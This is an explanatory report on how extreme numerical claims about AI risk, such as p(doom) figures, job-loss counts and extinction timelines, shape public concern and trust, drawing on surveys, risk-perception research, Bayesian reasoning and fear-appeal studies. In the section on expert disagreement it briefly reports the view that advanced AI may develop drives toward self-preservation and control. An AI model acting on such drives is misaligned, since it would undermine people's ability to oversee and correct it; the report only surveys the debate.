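# How extreme numerical claims by technologists affect public concern about AI and trust in the people who make them

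## What technologists claim, and what the numbers mean

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the people who build artificial intelligence (AI), invest in it or study it have often used extreme numbers to describe it to the public. Some of the numbers are warnings, such as a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone. Others are closer to promises, such as machines thousands of times more intelligent than people. Many of the speakers run or work for the companies that make the systems, so listeners learn something about both the technology and the people building it.

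Such claims could change both concern, meaning how worried people are about AI, and trust, meaning whether people think the speakers are competent, honest and not working against them. The two can move in opposite directions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an article from September 2026, offers an analogy in which Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. A passenger who believes this will worry more about flying and probably think less of Boeing, though perhaps better of the head of safety. A passenger who thinks it is a stunt will worry no more than before but trust the speaker less.

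### Five kinds of claim

A magnitude claim is a statement about AI whose force lies in its size. Probabilities are the best-known kind. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Near the top of the range is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate of 99% Field (2025) cites in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

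In 2024 Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted machines 10,000 times smarter than people within about ten years. It is hard to know what would make this true, because intelligence has no scale on which to measure such a multiple. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. A forecast can eventually be checked if it multiplies something countable, such as work hours. The 2025 report of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which repeatedly surveys AI specialists about the future, gives the median expert's forecast that AI will assist in 18% of American work hours, roughly four times the level when the panel answered.

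Comparisons often contain no number. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement, which Field quotes, placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war" as a global priority. The signatories compared how much attention these dangers deserve, but readers can easily think they compared how likely the dangers are. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a stronger claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, that "no other human activity poses this level of danger." Speakers who have AI's benefits in mind usually compare it to electricity, but the same comparison can be a warning. Laura Weidinger, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, argued that if AI will be "as transformational as electricity", society should be deliberate about introducing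 it.

Some claims state how much AI will affect, either as a share or as a count. Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Fortune (2023) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that up to 300 million jobs in the United States and Europe "could be at risk", which could include jobs that change as well as jobs that disappear.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Researchers usually attach probabilities to their dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The second date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before. Attaching a 10% chance to a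 date makes a prediction more careful but also much harder to hold anyone to, because the date can pass without proving the prediction wrong.

### What p(doom) means

The most alarming of these numbers is p(doom), researchers' half-joking name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published p(doom) figures don't all refer to the same outcome, although the notation, borrowed from the mathematical p(x) for the probability of x, gives the impression that they do.

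| Person | Figure | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | An existential catastrophe that AI causes | Field |
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | An existential catastrophe that AI causes | Field |

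*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% and gave no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

The estimates refer to different outcomes. "Really, really badly" could include many outcomes that most people would survive, and "existential catastrophe" usually includes a permanent loss of human control as well as death. Amodei's 25% and Hinton's 10% to 20% therefore do not show that Amodei is more frightened than Hinton.

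Time spans matter just as much. Suppose the danger were 10% in every decade. The chance of getting through ten decades would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of catastrophe within the century. A 20% chance spread evenly over a century comes to only about 2% per decade. So "10% within the next decade" can be a far stronger claim than "20%" over a century. The constant rate is a simplification. Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, called the current risk "low" but was worried about later systems that could improve themselves, according to Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI 'could kill us all'*.

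Conditions are the easiest part to lose. Williams's 70% applies to a world without regulation or a slowdown. To get an overall figure one has to weigh both worlds:

P(doom) = P(doom, given no restraint) × P(no restraint) + P(doom, given restraint) × P(restraint)

If the chance of restraint were 50% and the risk under restraint were 10%, the overall risk would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 40%. With an 80% chance of restraint, it would be 22%. These inputs are invented, but they show that someone could share Williams's view of an unrestrained race and still have a much lower p(doom). Unconditional figures have a related ambiguity, because people can report the same high number for different reasons. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, distinguishes people who think the world cannot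 prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. The page warns that if the public mistakes the second view for the first, the number could become self-fulfilling, because people do not work to prevent what they think is inevitable.

Extinction forecasts lack a base rate, a record of how often the event has happened in similar cases. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can collect a few hundred such days and check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that the percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. Davila Montenegro (2026) takes a milder position in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, and it seems the better one. Researchers can still study mechanisms, test components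 and collect expert judgements, but a credible forecast has to state its assumptions and which observations would change it. Most p(doom) figures reach the public without either.

These numbers express degrees of belief, and it is not always clear how firmly the speakers hold them. Axios suggests that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It must sometimes mean more than that, because some of the people who give the number are alarmed by it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

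### How the claims compare with surveys of researchers

Whether a figure is extreme depends partly on what other people in the field would say. The best-known survey of their views is the one Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI has changed a great deal in the three years since, so the results are out of date, but they remain the usual point of reference. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who received this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats both figures. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, but a minority with very high answers pulled the mean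 up to about three times the median, so a journalist can truthfully report either number.

The other respondents received one of two variants. One asked only about catastrophe through human inability to control AI, which is one of several routes to the outcome in the general question and so cannot be more probable than that outcome. Yet the median for the narrower question was higher, at 10%, according to the *FAQ* in which AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, answers its critics. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests how much the wording affects the answers. The *FAQ* also discusses a larger effect, which Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023. A group of respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and supplied examples of rare events,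 such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that only one study has observed the effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those given by researchers who have not.

Some AI researchers objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that few respondents were likely to be doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions specified no mechanism by which humanity would die. AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who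 had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5% median as everyone else. The group largely agrees with Dietterich that few respondents were likely to be doing a careful risk analysis, and advises readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential risk was not their main worry (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with the 5% estimate, since a researcher may give that number when asked for one and never bring up extinction unprompted. The answers also depend on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk received almost the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023, and its median answer was around 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before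 and After a Public Event* gives the audience's choice to attend as one likely reason for the difference.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why people with similar training disagree so widely about AI's risks. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves. Those in the second saw it as more like a new species, and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated, and was less familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are.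 Field takes the link between unfamiliarity and scepticism to mean that unfamiliarity makes experts more sceptical of catastrophic risk. It may, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about instrumental convergence, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers. The survey shows more convincingly that the experts disagree about what kind of thing AI is, which arguing over percentages won't settle.

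More recent surveys show the range of views now common among experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates that experts gave in May and June 2026 of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. If it progresses rapidly, the median was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

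Hinton's 10% to 20% is above the middle of the range of researchers' estimates but not unusual. Grace and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 10% figure has become common enough to appear in the title of a 2026 study that put the 2023 question to 241 AI models, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Hubinger's figure looks the same but is a much bolder claim, since it concerns everyone's death within a decade. The 2026 panel's median expert gave 10% to a lesser disaster by 2100, assuming rapid progress. Yampolskiy's 99% and Williams's 70% in three years are well outside the ordinary range, though that does not show whether they are wrong.

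### Exaggerated, heard as exaggerated, or sincerely meant

A claim is an exaggeration if it is larger than the speaker's evidence or own belief supports. This is hard to show for p(doom), because people dispute what the evidence supports and nobody can check what a speaker believes. Exaggeration is easier to identify when a claim is retold. In January 2024, headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the question also covered severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges some evidence that the respondents' probability of literal extinction was low. Shendruk's article, which aims to make readers more careful with such numbers, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which is about six years sooner.

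Perceived exaggeration is the listener's judgement, and it can be mistaken. Scientific American ran a headline accusing the 2023 survey of exaggerating, and van Erven spoke of "vague, hyped-up notions", but as far as anyone knows, the respondents had given their actual views. Listeners can also miss a real exaggeration, as most readers of the January headlines presumably did.

The remaining possibility is that a speaker sincerely holds an extreme belief. Coxon seems to be an example, because he or she left a job over the issue and wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", as quoted by Zeteo. In the same post, Coxon asserted that many executives and senior researchers soften what they tell the press in order to sound sensible. If so, some public numbers are lower than the speakers' private ones. A sincere speaker may still claim more than the evidence supports, but sincerity bears on honesty,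 which is a large part of what people judge when they decide whether to trust someone.

### Concern, priority and trust

Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk. Priority is how high they rank that risk among the issues that decide their vote or their actions. Pollsters measure concern far more often because it takes a single question, and readers tend to mistake the result for priority. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders reported a poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, in which 64% of American adults chose "too fast" and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The second figure doesn't show that the issue is a priority, because most of the same people also rated protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important, and the questions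 didn't make them choose among these goals. To measure priority, a pollster has to ask people to rank the issues or observe what they do.

Trust in a source is the belief that it is competent, honest and not acting against one's interest, and people can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Someone may accept that the head of an AI company understands the technology and is sincere about the danger, but still conclude that a person who puts the risk at 25% and keeps building is not acting in the public's interest. When an employee resigns with a warning, people may also come to trust the employee more and the company less. A poll with questions only about "the AI industry" will measure only the drop in trust.

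## What theories of risk perception predict

People's concern about a danger depends on more than the number of deaths it causes. Cars kill far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet many people feel less safe near a reactor than on a motorway. Psychologists have studied such mismatches since the 1970s, and their theories suggest several, sometimes conflicting, ways people might respond to extreme numerical claims about AI.

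### Dread and the unknown

The psychometric paradigm is a research tradition that explains these mismatches by the qualities people see in a hazard, such as whether they can control it. It began with *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies. Some judged how likely each item was to kill people, and others judged its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item 10 points and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed five times as risky got 50. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales.

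Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. These were the average ratings for three of the 30 items:

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Food preservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Voluntary | Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Timing of death or injury | Immediate | Delayed | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
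| Knowledge among people at risk | Known precisely | Not known | 3.6 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Knowledge among scientists | Known precisely | Not known | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Personal control | Uncontrollable | Controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Newness | New | Old | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Deaths at one time | One person | Large numbers | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Dread | Calm | Great dread | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Severity of a mishap | Certain not to be fatal | Certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

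Many of these ratings rise and fall together. In the 2013 data, the hazards people dreaded were usually also those they thought fatal (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match) and able to kill many people at once (0.68). Dread was only weakly related to how well the people at risk understood the hazard (−0.19). Factor analysis, a statistical method, combines each cluster of related ratings into a single variable called a factor, so that two scores can summarize nine ratings. A 1978 analysis combined catastrophe, certain death and gut fear into a factor called "dread risk", and newness, delayed effects, involuntary exposure and poor understanding into one called "unknown risk". Later studies added lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits to the dread factor.

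In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic mapped 81 hazards on two scales, dread and unknown risk. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste were both dreaded and unfamiliar. Handguns and nuclear war were dreaded but familiar, microwave ovens were unfamiliar but hardly dreaded, and bicycles were neither dreaded nor unfamiliar. The more dreaded a hazard was, the riskier ordinary people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed estimates of annual deaths much more closely.

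The dread part of this theory has held up well. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as people had 35 years earlier (a correlation of 0.83). Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence, and found that the nine scales accounted for about 82% of the differences in how risky people thought they were. One main component, which resembled dread, accounted for most of that 82%. Unknown risk did not emerge as a clearly separate factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports that the nine ratings did not always form the two expected clusters for Covid-19 and mpox either.

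People who rate a risk as high do not always want action to reduce it. In 1978 people mostly wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between risk ratings and desired reductions. Their participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average considered that level of risk acceptable. This result is tentative because only 33 people gave risk scores, but it is another example of the gap between concern and priority.

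### Where AI falls

A claim that AI could kill everyone describes huge numbers of deaths, no personal control and exposure that nobody chose, which are most of the features that make people dread a risk. People do seem to see it that way. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a study in which registered American voters and AI experts gave separate ratings for the likelihood and impact of 18 harmful scenarios. Both groups thought existential outcomes, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but much worse if they happened. Voters rated the existential outcomes as more likely than experts did.

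Nuclear war has a similar profile. People dread it but think it fairly unlikely, according to *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*. This matters for p(doom) because a probability can only change how likely people think an outcome is. If people worry in proportion to likelihood multiplied by impact, a credible 10% from an expert could make them much more worried. If worry mostly follows dread, it has less room to grow, since an outcome that kills everyone is already about as dreadful as an outcome can be. None of the nine scales measures how likely a mishap is, so doubling a p(doom) from 10% to 20% need not change any of the ratings.

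Claims about jobs should work differently from claims about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports a factor analysis of people's worries, in which existential and immediate risks of AI belonged to separate factors. Someone could therefore become much more worried about extinction without changing their mind about unemployment.

It is less clear how much of the worry comes from AI being new. If most of it does, worry should fade as people get used to the technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence and thought their work was causing unintended consequences. Those views did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, although AI became more common in everyday life. But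 one year is a short test, and AI changed so much in that time that it may have kept becoming unfamiliar again as people got used to it.

People's opinions of AI depend on the benefits they expect as well as on dread. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes German research in which people judged a wide range of AI applications and imagined futures, and expected benefits influenced their overall judgments more than risks did. Listeners also differ before they hear any claim. People who find one kind of technology threatening tend to feel the same about others, according to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026). Most of this research records what people think of AI at one moment. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as important influences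 but finds little systematic research on how risk perceptions form, which we would need to understand to predict the effect of a claim.

### Why a bigger number may not mean more worry

Experiments with other large numbers suggest that a 20% chance of catastrophe would not worry people twice as much as a 10% chance, as it would if they multiplied probability by harm. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This is called insensitivity to scale. The respondents seem to have based their offers on their feeling about a drowning bird, which was much the same whatever the number.

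Slovic and others use the term "psychic numbing" for the same weakness when the victims are people. In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, participants considered clean-water aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. They valued it more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000, although the number of lives was identical. One simple way to describe numbing is to suppose that the feeling grows with a power of the number of deaths:

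feeling = N^b, with b less than 1

If b were 0.5, a disaster with 100 times as many deaths would feel only 10 times as bad. Most people don't treat extinction as an exception to this rule, even though it would also prevent all future generations. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought the step from peace to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to 100%.

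People often attend to a count and neglect the denominator, the total it comes from. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of every 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of every 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high. A count such as 300 million jobs may therefore sound worse than the share of all jobs it represents. Wording matters more to people with low numeracy, meaning difficulty with numbers. Ellen Peters and colleagues (2006) described the danger that a psychiatric patient would become violent either as 10% or as 10 out of every 100 similar patients. Less numerate people saw more danger in the second version, while highly numerate people rated the two about equally. A risk stated as "one in ten" may therefore seem greater to some of the audience than the same risk stated as "10%".

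Anchoring works in the opposite direction from numbing. People who consider a number before making an estimate tend to give an estimate closer to that number, even when they know it is irrelevant. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before participants guessed what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. A listener who thinks a p(doom) of 99% is absurd could still give a higher estimate after hearing it than before. Anchoring may also help to explain why respondents gave such tiny extinction probabilities after seeing examples like death by lightning.

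Warnings of extinction also involve no particular victim, and according to the theory of the identifiable victim, one specific person moves people more than a statistic does. In the theory's best-known test, by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), participants could donate up to $5 to a charity. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average to $1.43. By this logic, the story of one person harmed by an AI system should move people more than a warning about eight billion people. However, a 2016 meta-analysis found only a very small average effect, and a replication with about 1,000 people, published in 2023, found none.

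Even so, the size of a risk matters at the extremes. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, cites evidence that people do not worry seriously about an annual risk of death of one in a million, while most find one in a thousand or one in a hundred unacceptable. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is roughly one in a hundred per year, and a 1% chance is about one in a thousand, which most people would still reject. On this account, whether the chance is 1% or 10% matters much less to public concern than whether the risk is serious or negligible.

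### How a claim changes as it travels

Most people hear these numbers second-hand. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large social and economic effects. It treats information about a hazard as a signal that passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends. People at each station select some parts of the signal, drop others and add their own interpretation, and in doing so may strengthen or weaken it. The public's response then has further effects, such as lawsuits, new regulation or a loss of trust in a whole industry, which produce new signals. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it led to much stricter regulation and damaged confidence in nuclear power around the world.

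The framework names four features of information that tend to strengthen the response: how much of it there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. Magnitude claims rate highly on all four. A number also passes from station to station more easily than the conditions attached to it, such as those on Williams's 70%. When experts dispute a figure in public, they generate more coverage and make the subject seem less certain, so even a good rebuttal may add to concern.

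The people who start the process do not control how it ends. In the 1970s biologists warned of possible dangers from recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms, and were at first praised for their sense of responsibility. More frightening scenarios got more publicity, and by one account people ended up vilifying the same scientists.

The framework's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because it allows for both amplification and attenuation but doesn't predict which will happen. Amplification makes a claim more prominent without necessarily exaggerating it, but the word suggests that the experts' estimate is the true size of the risk and anything above it is overstated. That assumption is particularly poor for AI, where experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

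### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust usually grows slowly but that a single mishap can destroy it. The evidence came from an experiment in which 103 students rated how much each of 45 hypothetical pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Some of the news was good, such as careful training of employees, and some was bad, such as officials falsifying records. On a scale from −7 to +7, the bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 and the good news raised it by 3.07, according to a reanalysis described by Eiser and White (2006) in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*.

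Slovic offered several reasons for this asymmetry. Bad events, such as accidents and lies, are specific and easy to notice, while safe operation consists of days on which nothing happens. Journalists also report more bad news than good. According to food research, people also tend to find bad news more credible. In a 2001 study by Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich, participants trusted messages that a food colouring was harmful more than messages that it was safe.

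One weakness of the design is that the good and bad items were not always equally important, since falsifying records is a serious offence and holding public meetings is only a modest virtue. Another is that many people already disliked the nuclear industry. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared nuclear power with the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favourably, and separated single events from general policies. The asymmetry was weaker for policies than for events, and in pharmaceuticals good policies affected trust more than bad ones did.

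Prior attitudes seem to explain much of the rest. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004, *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it took new events as support for those views, but among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also found that people's existing trust in an industry played a role. But in an experiment that tested 393 student nurses on information about risks at work, Conchie and Burns (2008, *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*) found that bad news had more effect. Siegrist (2021, *Trust and Risk Perception*) concludes from a review of the field that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group, and that most studies rely on surveys, which reveal little about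 cause.

So the asymmetry does hold for undecided people, who matter most here because a public claim is most likely to change their minds. A technologist's failed dramatic forecast is the kind of specific bad event that they notice. Trust in the technologist's colleagues may fall too. In one of Eiser and White's studies, when participants read that a particular doctor had wrongly judged a situation to be safe, their trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less than their trust in that doctor.

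### What a warning can tell a rational listener

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how trust and concern are connected. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a technology is dangerous, and then someone warns about it. The listener believes this person would speak up in 90% of cases where the danger was real and in 30% of cases where it wasn't. The revised probability is:

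P(danger, given warning) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.330 ≈ 14%

The warning nearly triples the listener's estimate. Now suppose the listener thinks this person would speak up 90% of the time whether or not there was any danger:

P(danger, given warning) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.900 = 5%

The warning neither raises nor lowers the listener's estimate, because a speaker with this reputation for exaggeration is expected to warn equally often whether or not the danger is real. Someone who already thought the danger was 40% would still think so. Only the ratio of the two warning rates matters, whether 90 to 30 or 90 to 90. A reticent person who warns in 50% of dangerous cases and only 5% of safe ones would raise a listener's estimate from 5% to about 34%.

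People who warn constantly also lose the ability to reassure others by staying silent. If the more selective person in the first example stays silent, the listener's estimate falls from 5% to less than 1%. Silence from someone who is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real gives the listener no reason to change the estimate. A claim becomes uninformative when it no longer depends on the danger, not merely because it is exaggerated. If a speaker always doubled the true figure and everyone knew it, listeners could halve it.

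Real listeners rarely know which kind of speaker they are hearing. Suppose a listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the selective kind or the constant kind. After one warning, the listener's estimate of the danger rises from 5% to about 7%, and the probability that the speaker is the constant kind rises from 50% to about 73%. Because people who always warn give warnings much more often, a rational listener can trust the speaker less after a warning and still worry slightly more.

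A warning can lower concern only if the listener thinks warnings are more likely when there is no danger than when there is. Suppose a listener puts the chance of danger at 5% and expects a warning in 60% of dangerous cases and 90% of safe ones. Hearing a warning would lower that estimate to about 3%. Someone who thinks companies talk about apocalypse mainly to advertise ordinary products might reason this way.

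Eiser and White argue that the public distinguishes hits, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears when judging the people who manage risks. In their nuclear power experiment, however, accuracy hardly affected trust, while caution and openness increased it. When managers shut down a plant and warned residents because of what turned out to be a faulty alarm, trust rose more than it did after a correct public warning. It fell most when managers missed a real danger and concealed it. This suggests that a sincere warning that turns out to be wrong need not reduce trust. But the experiment covered only single incidents, and Eiser and White expected several false alarms in a row to produce a different result, the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning after earlier ones seemed false.

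### Four rival predictions

The simplest prediction is that magnitude claims raise concern. Theories of dread, anchoring and social amplification all imply this, as does Bayes' rule when the speaker seems selective. If people are numb to the size of the number, they might already be worried about AI, but changing 1% to 10% or 50% in the same message would make little difference to their answers. An experimenter can test this by varying only the number, but a poll taken after a famous claim cannot separate the number's effect from that of everything else in the news.

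The theories also allow for claims that reduce trust in the speaker without changing concern, as when listeners think the speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true. This loss of trust should be largest among people who already distrust the industry, and it should grow as forecasts with specific dates visibly fail. The remaining possibility is that concern rises while trust falls, either because listeners are unsure what kind of speaker they are hearing or because they believe the warning and blame the people building AI. In a poll that measured only worry, the warning would look like a success. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to measure concern and trust in the same people, ask about the speaker separately from the industry, and survey the same people again after the claim has had time to look right or wrong.

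## Experiments on warnings in other fields

Researchers were studying how people respond to warnings long before anyone began estimating p(doom). They have tested warnings about smoking, vaccines, global warming, tornadoes and icy roads. None of these risks closely resembles human extinction, but in each case people have to decide whether to believe a stranger about a danger they cannot yet see.

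### Whether frightening people works

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by showing or describing a threat, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. The best-known explanation of why fear appeals sometimes fail is the extended parallel process model, which Witte (1992) proposed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*. According to the model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to harm them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they are capable of it.

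People who feel able to act try to control the danger, for instance by giving up smoking. People who feel unable to act try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. The Communication Initiative, which summarizes the model for health campaigners, gives the example of a frightening anti-smoking message without advice. Such a message is likely to work on non-smokers, who only have to carry on as they are, and to fail with smokers.

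If this theory is right, extinction warnings should often fail. They describe an enormous threat, but most listeners don't work in AI or government and may not know of anything useful they can do about it.

The evidence supports only part of the model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message and another saw a less frightening one or none. The more frightening messages had a fairly small effect, moving people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had seen the more frightening message would be closer to the recommended position than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time.

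The effect varied with the kind of message:

| Kind of fear appeal | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assures people that they can act or that acting works | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends something people must keep doing | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
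| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |

Witte was right that efficacy matters, since messages with an assurance of efficacy worked about twice as well as those without one. But messages without one still worked a little, whereas the strong form of the theory predicts that they backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, recommended behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. They did backfire in some individual experiments. In one from 1966, smokers who saw the more frightening message followed its advice much less than the comparison group, but the sample had only 52 people. Averages can also hide a minority who react badly.

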